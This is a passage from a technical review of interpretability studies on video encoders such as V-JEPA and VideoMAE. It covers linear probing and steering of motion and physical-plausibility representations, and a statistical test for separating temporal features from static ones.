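| ViCLIP | 0.0012 | 0.042 | 0.0019 | 56.9 | 70.3 | 97.5 |
| VideoMAE | 0.0032 | 0.632 | 0.045 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 95.7 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, large | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.031 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 98.8 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, giant | 0.039 | 0.167 | 0.074 | 79.7 | 84.7 | 98.6 |

SigLIP has no value for reversal because reversing a clip only reorders its tokens. V-JEPA is the only encoder whose response to all three changes is clearly shared across clips, and probes on its features predict time direction and speed best. But its reversal $\kappa$ is 0.037, so less than 4% of the change in its representation, measured by squared size, is common to all clips, and the rest depends on the individual clip.

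Reversing a video changes VideoMAE's tokens much more than V-JEPA's. Relative to the tokens' normal variation, the change is 0.502 for VideoMAE and 0.064 for the large V-JEPA. But VideoMAE's tokens change differently in almost every clip, and its probe predicts the direction of time no better than SigLIP's. A large response to reversal is therefore not evidence of a feature for the direction of time.

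VideoMAE's high consistency for speed is harder to interpret. A simple rule based on eight pairs of clips recognised the slowed versions with 100% accuracy, while the linear probe reached 76.8%. The encoder may be detecting a by-product of the editing. If slowing a clip repeats some frames, for example, a token that covers two identical frames would reveal the edit, whatever the object's speed.

### Starting position gives away the direction

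The probes for motion direction score between 95.7% and 98.8% for all five encoders, including SigLIP, which processes each frame without information from the others. Kim and colleagues explain that the first time step is enough to solve the task, because objects that start on the left usually move right. A probe can therefore predict the direction from the starting side alone.

This also weakens the mirror result for V-JEPA, since some of the shared change could represent which side an object starts on. In videos of a moving ball, researchers can choose the starting position and direction independently, so that the starting position doesn't predict the direction.

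The speed probe has a similar weakness. A half-speed clip covers less of the action, so the object may not travel as far. A probe on SigLIP's features scored 73.5%, so static descriptions of the frames, kept in order, are already quite useful. In a harder test, Kim and colleagues showed two playbacks of the same clip, one above the other, and asked which was faster or whether they were equally fast. Guessing would score 33.3%, a probe on SigLIP's features scored 36.4%, and one on V-JEPA's scored 86.7%. V-JEPA's features therefore contain information about speed that a linear probe can't easily get from separate frames.

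Even so, a language model connected to V-JEPA and trained on ordinary captions and questions got only 33.7% of these comparisons right. It received the information about speed but hadn't learned to use it. After training that included altered clips, in which the correct answer depended on the alteration, it got 92.8% right.

Kim and colleagues tested what the fully trained model relied on by removing eight directions associated with speed from the tokens it received. On new combinations of speed changes, this lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 65.7%. Removing random directions that accounted for a similar share of the tokens lowered it only to 97.2%, so the language model evidently uses the speed directions to judge speed. However, these directions came from comparing normal clips with faster versions, so they may also include other differences between the two, such as how far an object travels.

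## Reading motion out of each layer and intervening on it

Concept discovery starts from the activations, and a person then names what it finds. With a linear probe, the researcher instead names a quantity first, such as speed, and then tests whether the activations contain it. Probing every layer also shows how deep in the network the quantity becomes readable.

To train a probe, researchers run labelled clips through an unchanged network and stop after layer $\ell$. They usually average all the tokens into one vector $h_\ell$ per clip. The probe is a weighted sum,

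$$\hat y = W h_\ell + b,$$

and training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until $\hat y$ is close to the known values. The researchers then test it on clips left out of training. For numbers they report $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions explain, and for yes-or-no questions they report accuracy.

A high score means the quantity is easy to read from that layer. It doesn't show that the network uses the quantity, and Li and colleagues object that the probe may be reading a pattern of positions instead of motion. A low score doesn't prove the information is missing, because a weighted sum can't extract everything a vector contains.

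### A jump a third of the way through

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2. They began with IntPhys, a set of computer-generated clips in matched pairs, one physically possible and one impossible. In the impossible clips, an object may vanish, change from a cube to a cone or suddenly reverse its path. The clips in a pair differ only at a single break point, so colour and texture are little help in telling which clip is possible.

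In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy jumped to 85–95%. It peaked in the middle third and then declined toward the output. The jump came at about the same relative depth in all three model sizes and for all three kinds of violation. A similar jump appeared in the largest VideoMAE-v2, but not reliably in the smaller versions.

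Joseph and colleagues call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. To check the decline in later layers, they trained a new predictor on each layer of V-JEPA 2 Large and measured how well its prediction errors flagged impossible events. The middle layers again gave the best results. Even the earliest layers did fairly well, probably because the predictor did some of the missing computation.

The readability of motion can rise and fall across layers in a similar way on real footage. In *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, Zhou (2026) probed a 12-layer VideoMAE-v2 trained further on dashcam clips. The overall amount of motion was most readable at layer 4 (counting from 0), with an $R^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.85 in the last layer. Whether a clip would lead to a collision was most readable in the last layer. Since the network had been trained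 to predict collisions, it makes sense that its final layers would favour that prediction over the motion measurements behind it.

Many things might become easier to read with depth, so Joseph and colleagues ran the same test on other tasks. Accuracy jumped similarly for telling shuffled clips from ordered ones, but not for counting objects, classifying ImageNet photographs or naming SSv2 actions. Accuracy on SSv2 could rise gradually because static clues give away some of its actions and each label also depends on hands and objects.

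### Speed early, direction later

To find out which quantities become readable at this depth, Joseph and colleagues made two sets of videos of a ball rolling across a plain floor, seen from above. In the first set, of 392 clips, the ball moves at constant speed, with seven starting positions for each combination of eight directions and seven speeds. In the second, of 280 clips, the ball starts at rest and accelerates steadily.

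Speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only at the Physics Emergence Zone. The horizontal and vertical parts of the velocity also became much easier to read there, as expected, because their signs depend on direction. For example, a ball moving at 5 metres per second has a horizontal velocity of +5 if it moves right and −5 if it moves left. Each V-JEPA 2 token covers two frames, so the amount of change within a token could reveal speed before attention combines information across tokens.

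Joseph and colleagues also conclude that the network doesn't derive acceleration from an intermediate representation of velocity, but their clips can't establish this. A ball that starts at rest with constant acceleration $a$ has speed $at$ after time $t$ and has travelled $\tfrac12 at^2$. Because all the clips have the same length, a probe could be used to compute the acceleration from the average speed or the distance covered. A better test would use clips with equal average speeds but different accelerations.

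Probes on single tokens help explain the delay for direction. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2 Large, information about direction is scattered across tokens, and no single token contains enough for a probe to read it. A probe on the average of all tokens combines this information and does moderately well. Between layers 7 and 8 of 24, direction suddenly becomes readable from individual tokens. At about the same depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame starts to work on the other half. The jump therefore happens partly because information that was already present spreads across the tokens.

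The same depth stands out in CLEVRER, a dataset of simulated scenes with several moving objects. But $R^2$ stays below 0.4, so the probes recover far less about each object's movement than about a single ball's.

### Reading an angle from several units

Angles are awkward for a linear probe, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. Joseph and colleagues therefore train the probe to predict the sine and cosine of the angle, which together identify a point on a circle.

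They also looked at individual units inside the MLPs of V-JEPA 2 and modelled each unit's activation as

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_c \cos\theta + \beta_s \sin\theta .$$

This curve peaks at one angle, the unit's preferred direction. By the end of the Physics Emergence Zone, most units respond strongly to direction, and their preferred directions cover the full circle. Drawn as arrows, the units form a ring. In layer 0 the arrows are disorganised, and speed produces no such ring at any depth the researchers show. The preferred directions of neurons in the primate visual cortex also cover the full circle.

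Suppose four units prefer 0° (right), 90° (up), 180° (left) and 270° (down), and each responds with 1 plus the cosine of the difference between the ball's direction and its own. For a ball moving at 30°, the responses are:

| Preferred direction | Response |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 + cos 30° = 1.866 |
| 90° | 1 + cos 60° = 1.5 |
| 180° | 1 + cos 150° = 0.134 |
| 270° | 1 + cos 240° = 0.5 |

Half the difference between opposite units gives the two coordinates:

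$$\cos\theta = \frac{1.866 - 0.134}{2} = 0.866, \qquad \sin\theta = \frac{1.5 - 0.5}{2} = 0.5 .$$

The only direction with this cosine and sine is 30°. The response of the unit that prefers 0° isn't enough on its own to identify the direction, because that unit also gives 1.866 for a ball moving at 330°. If all four responses doubled, both coordinates would double and the angle would stay the same.

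The dataset contains only eight directions, 45° apart. The smooth curves between them come from the fitted formula, so confirming their shape would require clips with intermediate angles.

### How many dimensions direction occupies

A ring fits into two dimensions, yet changing only those two did not effectively change the direction that a probe read from V-JEPA 2. Joseph and colleagues therefore looked for further copies of the information. They trained a probe, removed the directions it used from the activations, and trained another on what was left:

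$$X^{(k+1)} = X^{(k)} - X^{(k)} Q_k Q_k^\top .$$

$X^{(k)}$ holds the activations in round $k$, with one row per clip, and the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's directions. They repeated this until the probes came close to chance. For direction, reaching that point took about 40–50 features at the Physics Emergence Zone and up to 80 near the output. For telling possible from impossible clips, it took about 20. The direction scores rose and fell from one round to the next, which may be a sign of paired sine and cosine features. The speed scores showed no such pattern.

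The count depends on the stopping rule and on what counts as one feature. Each direction probe removes two dimensions, one for sine and one for cosine, and the paper's more detailed results list 136 dimensions for layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large.

The method can also overestimate the number by counting the same feature twice. Suppose the network stores a quantity along a single direction and a probe's estimate of that direction is off by 20°. Removing the estimated direction would leave sin 20°, or about 34%, of the signal's strength. Clips of one ball on a plain floor contain little noise, so the next probe might still detect what remains.

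### Steering the decoded direction

Steering tests the dimensionality in another way, by changing the activations and checking what a probe then reads. For a target angle $\theta^*$, Joseph and colleagues split each activation $x$ into the part that lies within the directions they had found and a remainder. They replaced the first part so that all the probes would predict $\theta^*$, and left the remainder unchanged:

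$$x^* = V c^* + (x - V V^\top x).$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe directions, and $c^*$ holds the new coordinates. At layer 8, steering with a single probe left an average error of more than 80°, while steering with all the probes brought it below 0.5°.

An error this small would follow almost automatically if the steering probes also measured the result. A separate experiment avoids this problem by measuring with a new probe. The researchers found the steering directions on 240 clips, trained the new probe on 103 others, and steered those 103 toward 90°. Without steering, the new probe's readings were 82.9° from the target on average. The error was still above 50° with one to five steering probes, and fell to 11.9° with 20. This is good evidence that direction is spread over many dimensions and that this spread isn't specific to one set of probes.

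But the new probe reads the same layer that the researchers changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether later layers respond to the new direction or whether V-JEPA 2 would predict a different path for the ball.

### Why discovery methods could miss direction

A quantity spread over dozens of dimensions won't appear as one cluster or one dictionary entry. K-means with eight centres would divide even a simple ring into arcs of about 45°, and a viewer might name one cluster "moving right" and the next "moving up and right". These clusters all cover parts of one variable, the direction of motion, but k-means doesn't show that they belong together.

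Sparse autoencoders have a similar difficulty. If activations can't be negative, even a flat ring needs at least three dictionary entries, because combinations of two can't cover every direction around a circle. Higher-dimensional codes need more. VTCD analyzes one attention head at a time, so it may capture only a fraction of a widely distributed code.

Removal tests could then underrate the concepts that researchers do find. Removing a correctly named "moving right" cluster might have little effect, because many other dimensions carry the same information. CRIS would show the cluster's importance only if enough of the trials removed most copies of that information together. Failing to find a clear motion concept is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent motion.

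### Direction and physical plausibility

Joseph and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA 2 doesn't reuse direction to judge physical plausibility the way a physics simulator would, even though both become readable at the same depth. They compared the dimensions from which their probes read direction and plausibility. From about layer 5 to layer 19 of V-JEPA 2 Large, only 6–13% of the plausibility dimensions lay within the direction dimensions, about as much as for random sets of the same size.

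The low overlap doesn't justify that conclusion. It shows that direction and plausibility are stored separately at a given layer, but not how the network computed either. The network could compute plausibility from direction and write the answer into new dimensions. A simulator that stores velocity in one variable and "impossible" in another would produce the same result.

The two abilities may instead share some of their mechanisms. In the Physics Emergence Zone, some attention heads attend mainly to tokens nearby in space and time, while others have a much longer range. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby tokens in these layers, rescaled the remaining attention weights and retested the probes. The table shows some of their results, and its last two columns give accuracy in percent.

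| Blocked attention | Direction ($R^2$) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Both of these together | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |

Under the combined condition, direction becomes almost impossible to read out, although ImageNet accuracy barely changes. Either intervention alone does little harm, so the network seems to have more than one route for direction information, and a test that blocked only one would have missed that route's importance. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that removing V-JEPA's most local heads did more damage than the heads' individual scores suggested.

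When the researchers block attention within three time steps, performance on physical plausibility falls almost to chance, but direction remains largely readable. The two tasks therefore depend on attention in different ways, even if some of the same heads contribute to both.

"Local" also understates how much the three-step condition blocks. V-JEPA 2 represents these clips in eight time steps, and the condition blocks a token's own step and the three on either side. That removes 44 of the 64 combinations of time steps, or 69%. The drop to 51.9% may simply show that judging plausibility requires information from across the clip.

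### Pushing VideoMAE toward "impossible"

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, tried to steer the judgement of plausibility itself in VideoMAE Base. Alam trained probes on IntPhys clips, took the weights of the layer-5 probe as a concept activation vector $v$, and added a multiple of it to every token:

$$\tilde z = z + \alpha v .$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the activations toward "impossible" and a negative one toward "possible". With $\alpha = 5$, the probe rated all 72 test clips impossible, and with $\alpha = -5$, it rated them all possible. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE can be steered directly.

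The measurement doesn't support this. The layer-5 probe computes a weighted sum, and adding the probe's own weights to the activations has to raise that sum. Alam also added the vector at other layers and found no effect from layer 6 onward. Alam takes this as evidence that the relevant representation is localised, but a change at layer 6 or later can't affect a reading taken at layer 5. Changes at layers 0 to 4 carried forward to the probe, so the vector's effect persists through some of the network's processing. Alam didn't test whether adding the vector affects anything after layer 5.

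Alam's probe results only partly match those of Joseph and colleagues. Accuracy did not jump between layer 0 (69.8%) and layer 5 (70.1%), which is consistent with the unreliable results for smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2. However, Alam reverses any probe that scores below 50%, so a probe that was right 40% of the time would be reported as 60% accurate. This makes the reported accuracies hard to compare with a chance level of 50%.

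In VideoMAE Base, Alam needed only two or three rounds of repeated probing to bring accuracy near chance, compared with about 20 in V-JEPA 2. VideoMAE Base may represent plausibility more compactly, but its probe also started at 70% accuracy, so there was less information to remove. Alam found an angle of 90° between plausibility and motion direction, which agrees with the low overlap in V-JEPA 2. However, almost any two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

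### Comparing training methods

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* tests whether these results depend on how a network was trained. The researchers compared the V-JEPA and VideoMAE families with LTX-Video, which generates videos by gradually removing noise. They trained three kinds of probe at four depths: a linear probe, a small MLP, and an attentive probe that can relate tokens across time.

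One of the two datasets was IntPhys 2, in which each scene has two possible and two impossible clips. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, which would happen about 17% of the time with random scores. The other was an adapted part of Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), with 4,943 pairs of similar clips, one plausible and one implausible. The probe has to classify both clips in a pair correctly, which would happen 25% of the time with independent guesses. The table gives the best percentage for the largest version of each model.

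| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, MLP | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, MLP | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 54.2 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 71.9 | 92.5 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 35.3 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
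| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 45.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

No training method scores best on every test. V-JEPA leads on MVP with the stronger probes, and VideoMAE has the highest score on IntPhys 2. But IntPhys 2 has only 51 test scenes, so each scene counts for about two percentage points, and chance could explain most of the differences there. LTX-Video does worst on both datasets with the attentive probe but has the highest score on MVP with a linear probe.

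The type of probe often affects the score more than the choice of model does. On MVP, V-JEPA scores roughly twice as high with an attentive probe as with a linear one. When the researchers shuffled the training labels within each pair, the attentive probes scored only 9–17%, so their high scores didn't come from memorising the format of the test. However, an attentive probe can compute relations between tokens that the network never computed, so it is weaker evidence than a linear probe of what the network itself represents.

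Tests with altered clips confirm that most of the probes needed more than one frame. Repeating a single frame lowered the MLP scores on MVP by 58–87 points. V-JEPA's score fell to zero, below chance. This can happen because the two clips of a pair look almost alike once nothing moves, so the probe gives both the same answer and gets one wrong. Shuffling the frames lowered the MLP scores by 25–48 points. On IntPhys 2, however, shuffling made no difference to V-JEPA 2.1 with a linear or an attentive probe, so those scores may depend on having several frames but not on their order.

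The depth profiles match those of Joseph and colleagues in the early layers. A quarter of the way through V-JEPA 2, the MLP probe scored 16% on IntPhys 2, about what guessing would score, and at three quarters it reached 54%. The profiles differ near the output, where all three probes had their best MVP scores on V-JEPA 2's last layer. Four depths are too few to show whether the rise is sudden.

### Near chance on the same physics clips

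In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) also used linear probes on IntPhys 2, with V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, and found results near chance at every depth. They attribute the contrast with the original IntPhys to the new dataset's more complex and varied scenes. That explanation doesn't account for the comparison of training methods, where linear probes scored well above chance on IntPhys 2.

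The scoring may make a real but small signal hard to detect when there are many different scenes. Musa and colleagues pooled the clips from all scenes and computed the ROC AUC, the probability that a random clip of one kind scores higher than a random clip of the other. Suppose the possible clips in one scene score 0.8 and 0.7 and the impossible ones 0.6 and 0.5, while in another scene the possible clips score 0.4 and 0.3 and the impossible ones 0.2 and 0.1. Every possible clip outscores the impossible clips in its own scene, but the AUC is only 0.75 because the impossible clips in the first scene outscore the possible clips in the second.

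Camera motion was much easier to read. Across 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the camera pans left, the average AUC was 93.8% for VideoMAE-v2 and 91.0% for V-JEPA 2 Large. The best layers were usually 60–70% of the way through the model, but much of the information was available at 20%, earlier than the jump Joseph and colleagues found for a ball's direction. A pan shifts the whole picture, so averaging the tokens may combine many weak local signals that agree, whereas a small ball affects only a few tokens.

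Musa and colleagues also found that the activations from successive moments of a clip follow a smooth curve. They compared two paths between the activations at two moments: a straight line and a curve fitted through the activations in between. The curve stayed closer to real activations, but the test favours it by measuring distance to the same activations it was fitted through. Still, shifting activations in a straight line along one vector, as Alam did, could move them away from anything a real clip would produce.

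### Readable but unused

Motion may have no effect on a model's output even when probes can read it accurately. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a video language model on simple shapes moving left, right, up or down. A linear probe on the model's vision encoder identified the direction 99.8% of the time, and probes at the position where the model produces its answer averaged 95.3%. The model's answers were right 27.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Training on 100,000 synthetic videos raised the accuracy of its answers to 99.7% on new videos of the same kind.

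Kim and colleagues traced information about speed through a language model connected to V-JEPA. Probes were almost as accurate after the connection to the language model (83.5%) as on the encoder's own features, but only 47–54% accurate at the position of the answer. Most of the information about speed was therefore no longer readable when the model had to answer, whereas in Lee and colleagues' model the information about direction was still there but went unused.

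The driving network gives similar results without a language model. Zhou compressed its tokens in several ways, cutting the computation roughly in half, and measured how much readable motion information each method preserved. The amount preserved didn't predict which methods remained best at telling dangerous clips from harmless ones with a lot of movement.

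## Synthetic ball videos and a test that static features should not pass

Because of the coupling problem, a probe may predict a ball's direction almost perfectly even when the network has no feature for direction. Suppose one static feature responds to a ball at position $x$ and another to a ball slightly further left, at $x-\delta$. When the ball moves left, the two features become active one after the other, and together they look like a feature for leftward motion. A heatmap that follows the ball also doesn't show whether the network has a feature for direction.

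*Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) compares video networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. The researchers trained decoders to read the direction of motion from neural and network responses to naturalistic videos, then tested them on versions with the objects' appearance removed. The decoders for neural activity still worked, but those for the video networks fell to chance. The network decoders had evidently relied on appearance, though the networks may still have contained motion information that decoders could do without on the naturalistic videos.

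Li and colleagues' No-False-Positives (NFP) test is applied to one feature at a time, on videos designed so that every static feature has an expected score of zero.

### A ball on a plain background

Each of the 3,000 test clips has 16 frames and shows a white ball on a uniform grey background. The ball's size and colour never change, so frames differ only in the ball's position.

At each time step, Li and colleagues take the token that contains the ball's centre and measure the feature's activation there. Let $\psi_w(V,t)$ be this activation for feature $w$ in clip $V$ at time $t$. The feature is static if there is a function $g$ such that

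$$\psi_w(V,t) = g(x_t, y_t)$$

for every clip and time step, where $(x_t, y_t)$ is the ball's position. A static feature therefore has the same value whenever the ball is in the same place. It can't depend on where the ball was earlier, how fast it is moving or which frame of the clip it is.

The clips have to meet four conditions:

- The ball starts at a random point in a large region, with every point equally likely.
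- The starting point is independent of how the ball moves.
- The region extends beyond the screen on every side by at least the largest displacement of any ball. At every time step, the ball could then be anywhere on the screen. Some balls enter or leave during a clip, and some never appear.
- While the ball's centre is off the screen, the activation counts as zero.

The test then compares the activation with a motion quantity $\tau$, such as speed. For each clip, it computes the covariance over the $T$ time steps,

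$$C_w(V) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\psi_w(V,t)-\bar\psi_w(V)\big)\big(\tau(V,t)-\bar\tau(V)\big),$$

which is positive if the activation tends to be high when $\tau$ is high. A feature passes as temporal if its average covariance over all the clips is clearly different from zero.

### Six starting positions

Suppose a one-dimensional screen has only the positions 1, 2 and 3. The ball's velocity is 0, 1 and 2 over three time steps, so it stays put, then moves one place right, then two. If the ball can start at any position from −2 to 3, it can be at any screen position at any time step. In this example, a static feature's activation equals the ball's position while the ball is on the screen.

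| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Covariance with velocity | Correlation with velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.87 |
| **Average** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |

Across the clips, the feature's activations at each time step are 1, 2, 3 and three zeros, so the average activation is the same at every time step and the covariances with velocity cancel out. In any single clip, though, the feature can seem to follow the velocity or oppose it.

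Without the off-screen starts, the static feature would pass the test. If the ball could start only at 1, 2 or 3, the average activation would fall from 2 to 1.67 to 0, and the average covariance would be −0.67.

If a feature's activation equals the ball's velocity while the ball is visible, its average activation rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1 and its average covariance is 0.33, so it passes the test with enough clips.

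### The proof

The general proof has four steps.

1. The deviations $\tau(V,t)-\bar\tau(V)$ add up to zero within a clip, so the covariance simplifies to
$$C_w(V) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \psi_w(V,t)\big(\tau(V,t)-\bar\tau(V)\big).$$
2. Fix one pattern of movement and average over the starting points. The values of $\tau$ are the same for every start, so only the activation needs averaging.
3. For a static feature, that average is the integral of $g$ over the screen divided by the area of the starting region. Movement shifts the region of possible positions, but the region still covers the whole screen. The average is therefore the same number $\mu$ at every time step.
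4. The expected covariance is then $\frac{\mu}{T}\sum_t(\tau(V,t)-\bar\tau(V))$, which is zero because the deviations add up to zero.

The result holds for each pattern of movement separately, so it also holds for any mixture. It applies to any direction, including coordinate axes and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

### Why covariance, and how large is large enough

Using Pearson correlation instead of covariance would break the guarantee. Correlation divides each clip's covariance by how much the activation and the velocity vary in that clip, so a faint response can count as much as a strong one. In the example, the clips that start at −2 and 3 have covariances of 0.33 and −1, but correlations of 0.87 and −0.87. Across all the clips, the correlations no longer cancel out, and the static feature has an average correlation of 0.12. Li and colleagues give another counterexample, in which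 a static feature has an average correlation of −1/3.

The proof concerns the expected covariance, but in a sample of 3,000 clips, a static feature's average will be close to zero and rarely exactly zero. The researchers use a t-test to check whether its difference from zero could be due to chance. At the usual 5% level, about 38 of 768 static features would pass by chance for each motion quantity, so they divide the 5% by the number of features. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to about 5% per quantity.

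### What passed

Li and colleagues used five quantities: speed, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, the size of the acceleration, and direction. They tested the coordinate axes of each model's final layer and the features of an SAE trained on that layer's activations for SSv2 clips. To avoid flickering features, they trained the SAEs with a sparsity penalty instead of a TopK cut-off.

| Model | Axes that passed | Axes that passed for acceleration | SAE features that passed | SAE features with a usable result |
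|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned on SSv2 | 707 of 768 (92.1%) | 496 | 109 of 6,144 (1.77%) | 637 |
| VideoMAE | 540 of 768 (70.3%) | 515 | 172 of 6,144 (2.80%) | 571 |
| TimeSformer | 426 of 768 (55.5%) | 408 | 13 of 6,144 (0.21%) | 93 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 294 of 1,024 (28.7%) | 254 | 62 of 8,192 (0.76%) | 2,783 |
| DINOv2 | 0 of 768 | 0 | 0 of 6,144 | 597 |

The zeros for DINOv2, the image model that serves as a control, are what the proof predicts.

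The SAE percentages are low partly because most of these features, which come from videos of hands and household objects, never respond to the ball. Among the features with a usable result, 30% passed for VideoMAE, 17% for its fine-tuned version, 14% for TimeSformer and 2% for V-JEPA 2.

The percentages for the axes are high partly because the test is very sensitive. Li and colleagues measured this with artificial activations of 768 numbers, in which they planted five motion quantities, 100 kinds of constant content, 50 features that depend on position, and some noise. None of the 200 directions without motion content passed, but all 20 directions passed once motion made up 0.004% of their squared length. Real activations may be harder to test, but a trace of temporal information may still be enough for an axis to pass, even if the axis mainly encodes something static. The 92.1% therefore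 doesn't mean that motion takes up nine tenths of VideoMAE's representation.

An SAE trained on the artificial activations gave more selective results. Only 8 of its 6,144 features passed. On average, 58% of the squared length of these 8 features lay in the planted motion directions, compared with 0.3% for the other features.

This experiment confirms that the statistic and threshold work, but it doesn't test whether off-screen starts and full coverage have their intended effect. The planted position features had a random sign in each clip, so their covariances would cancel wherever the balls started. The evidence on those two design choices comes from DINOv2.

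### Acceleration and the choice of layer

In every video network, more axes passed the test for acceleration than for any other quantity. Li and colleagues doubt that the test causes this, because acceleration was the hardest quantity to detect in the artificial activations. For directions containing only one motion quantity, the t-statistic reached about 40 for speed but only 13 for acceleration.

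However, the pattern changes with the kind of feature. Among the SAE features of the fine-tuned VideoMAE, 66 passed for speed and 19 for acceleration. A pass also doesn't show that a feature encodes the quantity tested, since quantities can vary together. To limit this overlap, the researchers generated 4,000 possible movements and used linear programming to choose a mixture in which the five quantities barely covary. In another set of clips, they deliberately made speed and acceleration rise and fall together. Of the fine-tuned VideoMAE's SAE features that passed for acceleration on this set, 76% also passed for speed.

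Better clips can't fully solve this. Suppose a network encodes velocity $v$ along a direction $d_v$ and acceleration $a$ along $d_a$. For any number $\alpha$,

$$v\,d_v + a\,d_a = v\,(d_v + \alpha d_a) + (a - \alpha v)\,d_a .$$

Both sides describe the same activations, but they assign different directions to velocity. Which one is "the velocity feature" depends on whether the other concept is $a$ or $a-\alpha v$, which can't be determined from the activations. Li and colleagues also prove that no set of clips can separate velocity from every other motion quantity. With eight time steps, at least one quantity that could be separated from velocity if it were the only one considered will still have a covariance with velocity at least 6/7 as large as velocity's variance. They conclude that the test can show that a feature is temporal but not which motion it encodes.

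The ranking of the models also depends on the layer. In V-JEPA 2, 51.3% of axes passed at layer 5, 83.6% at layer 11 and 28.7% at layer 23, the last. In the fine-tuned VideoMAE, the share rose from 66.0% at layer 2 to 87.5% at layer 5 and 92.1% at the last layer. V-JEPA 2's low figure in the main results therefore reflects its final layer. Its peak in the middle of the network agrees with the probing experiments of Joseph and colleagues. The researchers tested axes but not SAE features in these earlier layers, so the SAE results provide little evidence about features in the middle of the networks.

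### Features that pass without encoding motion

By definition, a static feature cannot depend on the frame number, so a feature that only marks a frame's place in the clip counts as non-static even though it contains no information about movement. In the one-dimensional example, suppose a feature's activation is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the time step whenever the ball is visible. Its average covariance with velocity is 0.33, exactly the same as that of the real velocity feature.

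Video transformers often have access to the frame number. *Respiratory Status Detection with Video Transformers* (2026) explains that early models such as TimeSformer gave every token a learned label for its absolute position. VideoMAE also adds a code for time to each token. V-JEPA 2 uses relative positions instead, according to Assran and colleagues, but it might still infer a frame's position, for example because tokens at the start of a clip have no earlier neighbours. DINOv2 has no access to the frame number, so its clean result can't rule out this kind of false alarm in models that do.

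Li and colleagues did not test a frame-number feature. Whether one would pass depends on how each motion quantity changes, on average, over a clip. If average acceleration is the same at every time step, the covariances cancel out. If it rises or falls, the feature can pass. Acceleration is especially suspect because Li and colleagues define it as the change from one frame's velocity to the next, and the last frame has no next velocity. Filling that gap with a zero would make acceleration drop at the end of every clip, and any feature that marks the end of a clip could then pass. They don't say how they filled the gap, so this may or may not explain part of acceleration's prominence.

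The problem looks fixable. The linear program could also require each quantity to have the same average at all eight time steps. For five quantities, this would add only 35 equations to a problem with 4,000 possible movements.

The evidence for features that respond to movement itself is strongest for the fine-tuned VideoMAE. In the clips where speed and acceleration rise and fall together, the researchers drew the starting directions uniformly, so leftward and rightward movement balance at every time step. A feature that tracks only the frame number therefore shouldn't pass the test for horizontal or vertical velocity. In the fine-tuned VideoMAE, 17 SAE features still passed for horizontal velocity and 20 for vertical, while none did in the other three video networks.

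Besides frame number, a feature could count the time steps in which the ball is visible anywhere in the clip. The count uses several frames but doesn't represent movement. In the one-dimensional example, the feature's average activation at the ball is 0.83, then 1, then 0.67, so it would also pass with enough clips.

### Tokens that cover two frames

Each token in VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 covers two frames, so the ball can have two positions within one time step. Li and colleagues show that the proof still works if a static feature depends on a single reasonable summary of the two positions, such as their average. Moving the ball's starting position one place to the right moves the average by the same amount, so the coverage argument is unchanged. For the test, they average each motion quantity over the two frames, which leaves eight time steps.

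The difference between the ball's two positions, however, is the same wherever the ball starts, so a feature that depends on it can pass. The researchers regard this as correct because the difference is movement. But a pass in VideoMAE or V-JEPA 2 doesn't show that attention combined information from different time steps, since the token may have contained the movement before attention was applied. TimeSformer's tokens each cover a single frame, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

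An untrained VideoMAE would be a useful control. Random attention weights also mix information from different frames, so some axes might pass without any training. The comparison would show how many passes are due to training.

### Motion the test can miss

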